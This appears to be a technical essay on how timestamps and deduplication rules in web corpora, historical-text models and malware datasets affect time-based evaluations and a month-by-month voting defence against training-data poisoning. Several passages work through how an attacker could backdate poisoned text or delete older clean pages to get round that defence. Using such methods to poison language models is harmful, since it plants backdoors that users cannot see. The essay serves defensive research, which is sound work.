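Under RedPajama-V2's rule, the edit makes the original text look older. The 2022 capture no longer has a newer match, so it survives, and its date is three years closer to the true one. Without the edit, only the copy dated 2025 would survive.

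### What a small edit does

Small changes to a page are common, and under exact matching they reset the first-seen date. In their study of state media, Li and colleagues compared 3,000 articles that FineWeb contained more than once under the same address. The copies were identical in 59% of cases. In the other 41%, the news was the same but the headers, footers or page layout differed slightly, so exact matching would treat these articles as new.

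These repeats are common in FineWeb because its makers remove duplicates only within each crawl. They had found that removing duplicates across all crawls led to worse models. When the state-media team kept only the latest capture for each address, its English collection shrank from 79 million articles to 21 million. The average article had therefore appeared nearly four times, usually with a different capture date each time.

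Near-duplicate matching ignores small changes such as a new footer, so it can also miss a short poisoned comment. If a comment of the average length in Graf and colleagues' tests were added to a 1,500-word article, the similarity between the two versions would be roughly 0.97, and the method used for the Japanese corpus would almost certainly treat them as duplicates. Keeping the newest version would then preserve the poison, while keeping the oldest would preserve the clean article if the crawler had captured the page before the attack.

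Neither choice backdates the comment, because the poisoned version either has its own recent capture date or isn't in the dataset. Matching by address can backdate it.

### How these rules affect a monthly vote

The choice of rule also affects the date-based vote from the HuffPost example, in which 24 models each learn from one month of data. The consequences below are inferences from how the rules and the vote work.

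If an operator removes duplicates only within each month, one poisoned page can reach many models. An attacker who publishes the page once and leaves it online for 13 months may get it into 13 monthly crawls, enough to threaten a unanimous vote. The guarantee still holds because the attack began 13 months earlier and the dates show this, but after publishing, the attacker only has to keep the page online.

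If the operator keeps only the oldest exact copy, the unchanged page reaches only one model. The attacker can get around this by changing a word every month, but the attack still takes 13 months.

Keeping the newest copy creates a more serious problem, because a page published today can remove an older one from the dataset. Suppose an attacker copies clean pages from 13 earlier months and publishes the copies in December 2025. If an operator then removes the older duplicates and trains all 24 models from scratch, the original pages disappear from the data for those 13 months. The attack has then changed training data from long before it began, even though every capture date is correct.

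The attacker in this example can only delete clean text from the old months, not add poison to them. Changing a model this way would probably require deleting many pages. Even so, deleting old text breaks Wang and Feizi's assumption that an attack cannot affect samples from before it began. Li and colleagues' rule against using later data prevents the attack, as does saving each month's dataset when it is complete.

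Li and colleagues found that a single model trained month after month gets worse on old web text unless its training includes some older data. In one of their methods, half of each month's training text comes from earlier months. A poisoned page from 2019 could then reappear in training years later, with its correct date.

### Models that matched an older Wikipedia

Old text under new dates does little harm to a poisoning defence, but it can make a model's training cutoff misleading. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested which version of Wikipedia a model had learned best:

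1. They took 5,000 heavily edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured how well a model predicted the opening of each version. The measure, called perplexity, is lower when the model finds the text easier to predict.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

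The answer often differed from the date of the Wikipedia snapshot in the training data.

| Models | Wikipedia snapshot in the training data | Version the models fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None | Around January 2020 |

To find out why, they searched the training data for copies of the articles. They counted a document as a copy if changing less than 20% of it would turn it into one of the monthly versions, and gave it the date of the closest version. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023.

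Many of the older versions came from web crawls. Weber and colleagues report that the first RedPajama dataset contains five crawls, from 2019 to 2023, as well as C4. They removed duplicates only within parts of each crawl, so several old versions of an article could survive beside the single version from the 2023 Wikipedia snapshot. Even a crawl from 2023 contains Wikipedia text from years earlier, because other websites copy articles and don't update the copies.

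FalconRW shows the effect of these copies most clearly. Its makers excluded every page from Wikipedia itself, but the model still learned Wikipedia text from other sites.

Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, which includes its Wikipedia snapshot three times and has relatively little crawled text. Cheng and colleagues also tested a version of Pythia trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. It no longer had a clear best match with Wikipedia from March 2020 and fitted older versions better. Removing duplicates made this model's knowledge older because it removed the extra copies of the newest text.

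The method worked better for articles that don't change after publication. In a separate test with *New York Times* articles, the older models' perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when their crawl data ended. Extra copies of a 2018 news story still date from 2018, whereas extra copies of a Wikipedia article may contain information that editors have since corrected.

These results are dated, since all the models are from 2024 or earlier. Cheng and colleagues also made estimates for some models whose developers keep their data secret, but put those estimates in an appendix because they could not check them. One of the causes persists in more recent data. FineWeb contains crawls up to mid-2025 and still removes duplicates only within each crawl.

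A model with a March 2023 cutoff can't have learned from text written that April, but most of the text it learned from may be much older than March. Similarly, OpenAI says its crawled data for GPT-6 Astra ends in May 2026, but most of that text may have been written long before then.

Repeated text can also weaken a test meant to use only new material. TiC-LM sets aside some pages from each month to test models trained on earlier months, but it doesn't remove duplicates across months. A test page from July 2024 may therefore be a copy of a page in the model's training data from 2019. A date-limited evaluation should also check whether its test text appears in older crawls.

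### Later text with an early date

Collections of old printed material can have the opposite error, where a document is newer than its listed date. Several teams have trained language models only on historical text to test whether a model predicts events or inventions absent from its training data, and a single misdated modern document can spoil such a test.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text labelled as pre-1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws. The announcement attributes this knowledge to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. The larger model also had some knowledge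 of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Levine and colleagues say later text can get in when a modern document has a wrong date in its catalogue record, or when an old book contains a recent introduction or footnote. They attribute the Roosevelt answer only to "imperfect filtering" and don't identify the documents behind it, so it is unclear whether a wrong date was responsible.

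They also found that modern software for reading scanned pages can insert facts from its own training. The book's date and the scan would then both be correct, but the transcription would contain something that was never on the page.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two similar errors to likely sources. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on texts labelled 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the training data comes from a collection of digitised Harvard library books. The model still gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

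The sources are probably volumes of two long-running series. The collection's main date for a single book is the year it was printed, but for a series it may be the year the series began.

| Fact the model knew | Likely source | Year the series began |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia's founding in 1918 | *Mineral Resources of the United States* | 1882 |
| Civil Rights Act of 1964 | *Journal of the House of Representatives of the United States* | 1789 |

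The House journal volume was dated at least 175 years too early, although nobody entered a false year. The catalogue date was correct for the series but wrong for the volume. The source of a third answer, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, is not yet known.

### Two kinds of filter

The talkie team trained a classifier to recognise word sequences that don't belong in a pre-1931 document, and used it to remove whole documents. This can catch a modern book with a wrong date if its wording is recognisably modern. It may miss an old book with one modern footnote, since nearly all the text is from before 1931.

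For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues wrote rules that strip old documents of library stamps, catalogue numbers, donor notes, web addresses and details about publishers and editors. These rules help remove modern additions to a genuine old book, but they don't detect a modern volume that has passed the date check. A classifier like talkie's might have caught the House journal, which discusses Martin Luther King and the civil rights movement.

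Luo and colleagues compared both models on questions about historical events. They collected events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and kept 1,744 that a modern model could answer questions about correctly. Each question described an event and asked for an explanation and the year. The table counts answers that contained at least one correct detail not in the question.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
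|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 53.3% of 719 | 0.9% of 1,025 |
| TypewriterLM, trained on 287,860 example answers | 20.3% of 576 | 0.6% of 1,168 |
| TypewriterLM, trained on 1,030 example answers | 20.5% of 576 | 0.3% of 1,168 |

These results don't show that TypewriterLM's filters are better. The model recalled fewer events from after its cutoff, but also far fewer from before it, so it might have learned less from whatever modern text got in. The differences are also small, since 0.9% is about nine answers and 0.3% is three or four, and some of these may be lucky guesses. When Luo and colleagues also required the correct year, only one answer from the three models in the table still counted as a leak.

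They also measured how surprising each event's description was to a model, in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

For both talkie and TypewriterLM, the average was clearly higher for events after the cutoff, as expected if the models hadn't read about them. But an average over more than a thousand events barely changes if a model knows a few of them, so this test can miss isolated leaks.

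A small set of questions has the same weakness. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 and tested them on six presidential elections and six major events. No model correctly predicted anything from after its cutoff. This is good evidence against widespread leakage, but it can't rule out a few misdated documents on other subjects. He and colleagues acknowledge that digitised print can have wrong publication dates.

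### What the accidents suggest about deliberate backdating

The House journal shows that a pipeline can accept an early date even when the text plainly contradicts it. If nobody checks the text against its date, a deliberate forgery should be accepted at least as easily.

People found these leaks because models described events from after their cutoffs. A forger would avoid mentioning such events, since poisoned text doesn't need them. The leak rates of less than 1% therefore don't measure how often deliberate backdating would succeed.

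They also don't show how many misdated documents an attack would need. Luo and colleagues give one likely source for each of the two answers, but the corpus may contain other documents with the same facts, and a model may need a different number of documents to learn a backdoor than to learn a fact.

Harvard's catalogue is also hard for an outsider to change, whereas a blog's owner can type in any publication date. But the error with the series suggests a way to backdate text without changing the catalogue. If a dataset dates every volume by the year its series began, an attacker could get an article dated 1880 by publishing it in a new issue of a journal founded that year. Chat logs that date a whole conversation by its first message have the same weakness.

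For printed series, the remedy is to date each volume separately. Luo and colleagues plan a more detailed filter that accounts for this kind of catalogue error. For web pages, Common Crawl already dates each capture separately, so a pipeline only has to keep that date with the text from that capture.

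## Malware samples: first-seen dates where attackers already forge the alternatives

Developers of malware detectors can't assume that wrong dates in their data are accidents, as they were in Harvard's catalogue. A malware detector is a model that learns to classify files as malicious or harmless from examples of both. Criminals made many of those examples, and some of those criminals had a reason to lie about when they did.

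Researchers mostly date malware samples by build time or first-seen date. The build time, stored in the file, is when software assembled the program. Like a Git date, it comes from the maker's own computer, and the maker can change it. The first-seen date is when a scanning service, usually VirusTotal, first received the file, and the maker can't set it.

Suppose someone builds a malicious program in September 2026, gives it a build time in March 2019 and releases it, and VirusTotal first receives a copy on 14 September. An operator who sorts training data by build time would put the file in March 2019, while one who sorts by first-seen date would put it in September 2026. If both train a model on each month's data and have the models vote, backdating could affect only the first operator's vote.

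### Build times in Android and Windows files

AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg archive of more than 25 million Android apps, lists a build time for each app, taken from the modification date of the app's main code file. The archive's documentation, *Lists of APKs*, warns that these dates are "mostly unusable nowadays" because the vast majority of apps from Google Play appear to date from 1980, before Android existed. *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026) also found many apps dated 1 January 1981.

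Most of these dates are harmless defaults. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that all Android development tools released after 2016 remove the build time by default. The open-source app store F-Droid has a record of an ordinary app, KeepItUp, whose files are all dated 1 January 1981. Such a default is less dangerous than a plausible forgery because an operator can recognise it and use another date.

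Older apps usually have a realistic build time, but it may still be wrong. *MoonlightBox* (Li, Bissyandé and Klein, 2018) checked build times against the Android functions that each app uses. An app that uses a function Google introduced in 2016 can't date from 2014. More than 7% of apps failed this test, and malicious apps failed more often than harmless ones. The test gives the earliest possible date for a file, which a first-seen date cannot do. But it misses any false date later than the newest function in the app, so the true error rate is probably higher.

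Li, Bissyandé and Klein also compared build times with version numbers in 376,344 app histories, each with at least three versions. In 8.4% of the histories, at least one version had a later build time than the next version. A developer could cause this accidentally if their computer's clock was wrong.

They found that in a collection of 15,296 pairs of legitimate apps and malicious copies, the copy had an earlier build time than the original in 48% of cases. This is about what we would expect if build times contained no information about which app came first. Some pairs may have the original and the copy swapped, because the collection's makers assumed the harmless app was the original rather than comparing dates. Still, copiers have a motive to backdate, since an early date makes the copy look like the original.

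Windows programs store the build time as a number of seconds since the start of 1970. *Why are the module timestamps in Windows 10 so nonsensical?* (2018), by the Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen, explains that this number looks random in many of the system's own files because Microsoft replaced it with a hash of the file's contents. Microsoft wanted reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file, and a real build time would differ with every build. Windows mainly uses the field to tell whether a component has changed, and a hash works equally well for that. Microsoft (2024) adds that older systems would have ignored a separate field for the hash and kept using the timestamp.

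Hashes stored in the build-time field make forged dates harder to count. On the malware-sharing site MalwareBazaar, a rule that looks for Windows programs with build times in the future recorded 9,173 matches between October 2020 and May 2025. The page describes these as altered timestamps, but some may be hashes, because the field can hold any date up to 2106 and a random-looking hash would give a future date about 60% of the time. The site also doesn't give the number of files it checked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the matches.

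Forgery may have become more common. In a blog post from around 2012, the malware analyst behind Hexacorn wrote that malware makers occasionally erased or randomised the build time, but that this was "still not a very common practice".

A digital signature sometimes provides a second date to compare with the build date. According to the security company NCC Group, developers normally sign a Windows program within a few minutes of building it, so a large gap between building and signing is suspicious. But *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) found that only 3.7% of the Windows files in a year of VirusTotal data were signed.

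### How later samples inflated detection scores

Dates matter to malware researchers mainly because malware changes. Criminals release new versions of old programs, which researchers group into families, and new families appear. A detector in use has to recognise files newer than its training data, but researchers used to run tests in which the training data included files newer than the ones being tested.

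The usual way to test a detector was tenfold cross-validation. Researchers divide the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. The training data then contains files newer than many of the test files, including their close relatives. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflated the results of two well-known Android malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

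Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the results when 10% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious.

| How they divided the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
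|---|---|---|
| At random, across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Replacing the random split with a realistic one cut Drebin's score by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than 60%. Li, Bissyandé and Klein saw the same effect in a smaller experiment with a different detector. The detector typically recognised 206 to 243 of 500 malicious apps when the training and test sets were random, but only 128 to 166 when the training apps were older than the test apps.

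Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious files must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of harmless from malicious.
3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use, which they estimated at about 10% for Android apps.

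The third rule covers the share of malicious apps, not dates, but breaking it can hide the effect of the other two. With the correct time order, MaMaDroid still scored 0.96 when 90% of the training and test apps were malicious, but 0.32 when 10% were.

They also recommended testing a detector month by month and summarising the results as the area under the curve:

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2

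N is the number of months, fₖ is the score in month k, and the sum runs from the first month to the second-last. The result is close to a plain average of the monthly scores. Over the 24 test months, Drebin scored 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a third, deep-learning detector 0.64.

Retraining every month on all the apps so far raised Drebin's score to 0.82 and MaMaDroid's to 0.68. This was an ideal case, since somebody would have had to label all 71,988 new training apps correctly as they arrived. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

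The first two rules work only if the dates are right. Pendlebury and colleagues used AndroZoo's build times, as the archive recommended then. They checked about 25,000 apps against VirusTotal and reported that the first-seen date always matched the build time within the period they studied. It is unclear how close two dates had to be to count as a match. The result is surprising because *MoonlightBox* reported 7% impossible dates, though for a different set of apps. Pendlebury and colleagues advised other researchers to discard impossible dates and use the most reliable date available, such as VirusTotal's. Nobody could repeat their study on recent Google Play apps using build times, because most of those apps would be dated 1980.

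### Which dates newer datasets use

Time-ordered tests are now common, but researchers still disagree about which date to use. Chow and colleagues reviewed 42 Android malware datasets and found that 33 did not account for the differences between types of date. They began with two datasets that follow the *TESSERACT* rules, APIGraph and Transcendent. The same detectors did much better on APIGraph, where the best averaged 0.91, than on Transcendent, where it averaged 0.72. The type of date is only one of several differences between the datasets, so it may explain little of the gap.

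| Dataset | Files | Period | Date used |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph (2020) | 320,001 Android apps | 2012–2018 | VirusTotal first-seen date |
| Transcendent (2022) | 259,230 Android apps | 2014–2018 | Build time |
| EMBER2024 (2025) | 3.2 million files in six formats | September 2023 – December 2024 | VirusTotal first-seen date |
| Hypercube (2025) | About 196,000 Android apps | 2021–2023 | Google Play upload date |
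| LAMDA (2026) | More than 1 million Android apps | 12 years | Date AndroZoo collected the app |

*EMBER2024* is the largest of these and the only one that goes beyond Android. To build it, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) listed new arrivals at VirusTotal every day for 64 weeks and selected 50,500 files a week, using the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. For Windows files, they also give the detector the gap between the build time and the date of the signing certificate, so a suspicious date can be evidence of malware but doesn't determine where the file belongs in time.

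Chow and colleagues, who created Hypercube, argue for upload dates. They first showed that build times don't define a stable dataset. They drew samples of apps with build times from 2014 to 2018, three from everything in AndroZoo in 2025 and three from only what it had contained when the data for Transcendent was collected. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already known in 2014. Apps with old build times had kept arriving, so the data for 2017 was still changing years later. Sorting by first-seen date avoids this problem because no new file can arrive with an old first-seen date.

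They then compared the month in which each of 430,000 apps was uploaded to Google Play, from 2021 to 2023, with the month in which VirusTotal or AndroZoo first received it. A score of 1 means the months always agreed, and 0 means they never did. VirusTotal scored between 0.13 and 0.23, so roughly a fifth of the apps or fewer reached it in the month of publication. AndroZoo's scores were higher, from 0.24 to 0.76.

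A constant delay would be easy to correct, so they also shifted and stretched the dates to get the best possible fit. VirusTotal's dates still fitted at most 19% better than random dates after publication, and no better for malicious apps from 2023.

An app might reach Google Play in March and VirusTotal in July. That delay is a serious problem for an evaluation that claims to show what Google Play users faced in a given month, but it matters much less for a poisoning defence. If a collector gets all its files from VirusTotal, the app's birth date is in July, because the collector could not have obtained it earlier. Google Play's upload date would also be hard for a developer to forge, and Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2024) report that AndroZoo now supplies it. Most Windows programs have no equivalent date, because people download them from many places. Chow and colleagues note that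 BenchMFC, a paper presenting a Windows malware dataset, recommends VirusTotal's date as the best estimate.

### Files that arrive late or never

Van Liebergen and colleagues measured how long files circulate before VirusTotal gets them. They collected VirusTotal's reports for a year, from December 2020, and compared them with records from tens of millions of Windows computers that ran one security company's software. For files that were new to VirusTotal, appeared in both sources and had at least one antivirus detection, the results were:

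| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Seen on a user's computer first | 61% |
| Seen by VirusTotal first | 39% |
| Median delay before VirusTotal received the file | 4.4 hours |
| Mean delay | 21 days |
| Reached VirusTotal at least three months late | 12% |

The typical delay hardly matters when dates are only needed to the month, but one file in eight is dated at least three months after it began to circulate. The real delays may be longer, because the company's records covered only that year and it could have seen some of the files before then.

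These figures also leave out files that VirusTotal never received. The company had detected 11.9 million malicious files that did not appear in VirusTotal's reports that year. Van Liebergen and colleagues looked up a random million of them and found that 89% had never reached VirusTotal. A detector trained only on VirusTotal's files misses this malware, however accurate the dates are.

A file's maker can also postdate it by holding it back, or give it an earlier first-seen date by submitting it before release. Van Liebergen and colleagues note that malware developers often send VirusTotal their own files while still working on them. Some of the 39% that VirusTotal saw first may have arrived this way.

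VirusTotal receives the file itself, and subscribers to its feed can download it for a week, so defenders can examine it from the first day. Unlike an early timestamp on a secret file, an early submission therefore doesn't make the birth date wrong.

### Small changes make a file new

VirusTotal matches files by exact content, so every altered copy gets a new first-seen date. It received about a million new files a day at the end of 2021, and 89% of the files in the study's reports were new that year. Antivirus names were enough to assign 62% of the new files to a family immediately, which suggests that they were mostly variants of known malware. A 2021 first-seen date shows when that exact file reached VirusTotal, but the underlying program may be years older.

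Near-identical files can have different first-seen dates that are both correct. A poisoning defence can tolerate this, but in an evaluation it can bring back some of the bias that *TESSERACT* set out to remove. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates from EMBER2024 only within each week, so a file from the last week of training can have a near-identical copy in the first week of testing.

Their detector caught 94.5% of the malware in the test period while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. It is unclear how much near-copies contributed. The test files were also at most 12 weeks newer than the training data, whereas Pendlebury and colleagues tested over a two-year period. The score therefore doesn't show that detectors have stopped becoming less accurate over time.

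### Labels arrive after the files

A training file also needs a label, and the correct one may not be available on the first-seen date. VirusTotal scans each file with about 70 antivirus products, which sometimes miss new malware until their makers update them. Van Liebergen and colleagues found 600,000 files, or 0.3% of the new ones, that no product detected at first but at least four detected later. It took a median of seven days, and a mean of 24, for a report to show those four detections. The true share is probably higher, because 82% of all files had only one report and so no later result to compare.

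Researchers therefore wait before labelling. Pendlebury and colleagues used no apps from after 2016, partly because earlier research had found that antivirus results take about a year to settle. Joyce and colleagues retrieved each file's results again at least 90 days after the file first appeared. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and harmless if none did in a scan at least 30 days after its arrival. They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first. Labelling those files on the day they arrived would have trained the detector to treat them as harmless.

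Waiting to label files makes the labels more accurate, but it can let later knowledge into a test even when the files are in the right order. EMBER2024's training period ends on 21 September 2024, and its test period begins the next day. Every harmless label from the last four weeks of training relies on a scan at least 30 days after the file arrived, so someone training a detector on 22 September could not have had these labels. The effect on the scores may be small, but the *TESSERACT* rules don't prevent it because they order the files without considering when each was labeled.

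Late labels also affect the vote among monthly models. An operator who trains the September model on 1 October has to use provisional labels, and waiting 90 days delays the model until the end of December. If the operator later rebuilds an old model with updated labels, scans from after that month can change that model, even though no file's first-seen date has moved. As with the HuffPost headlines, saving the labels along with the files prevents this. This follows from how the vote works, but nobody seems to have tested it on malware.

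EMBER2024 records each file's first-seen date and latest scan date. Users can therefore remove every training file labeled from a scan after the test began, but this would leave no harmless files from the last four weeks of training.
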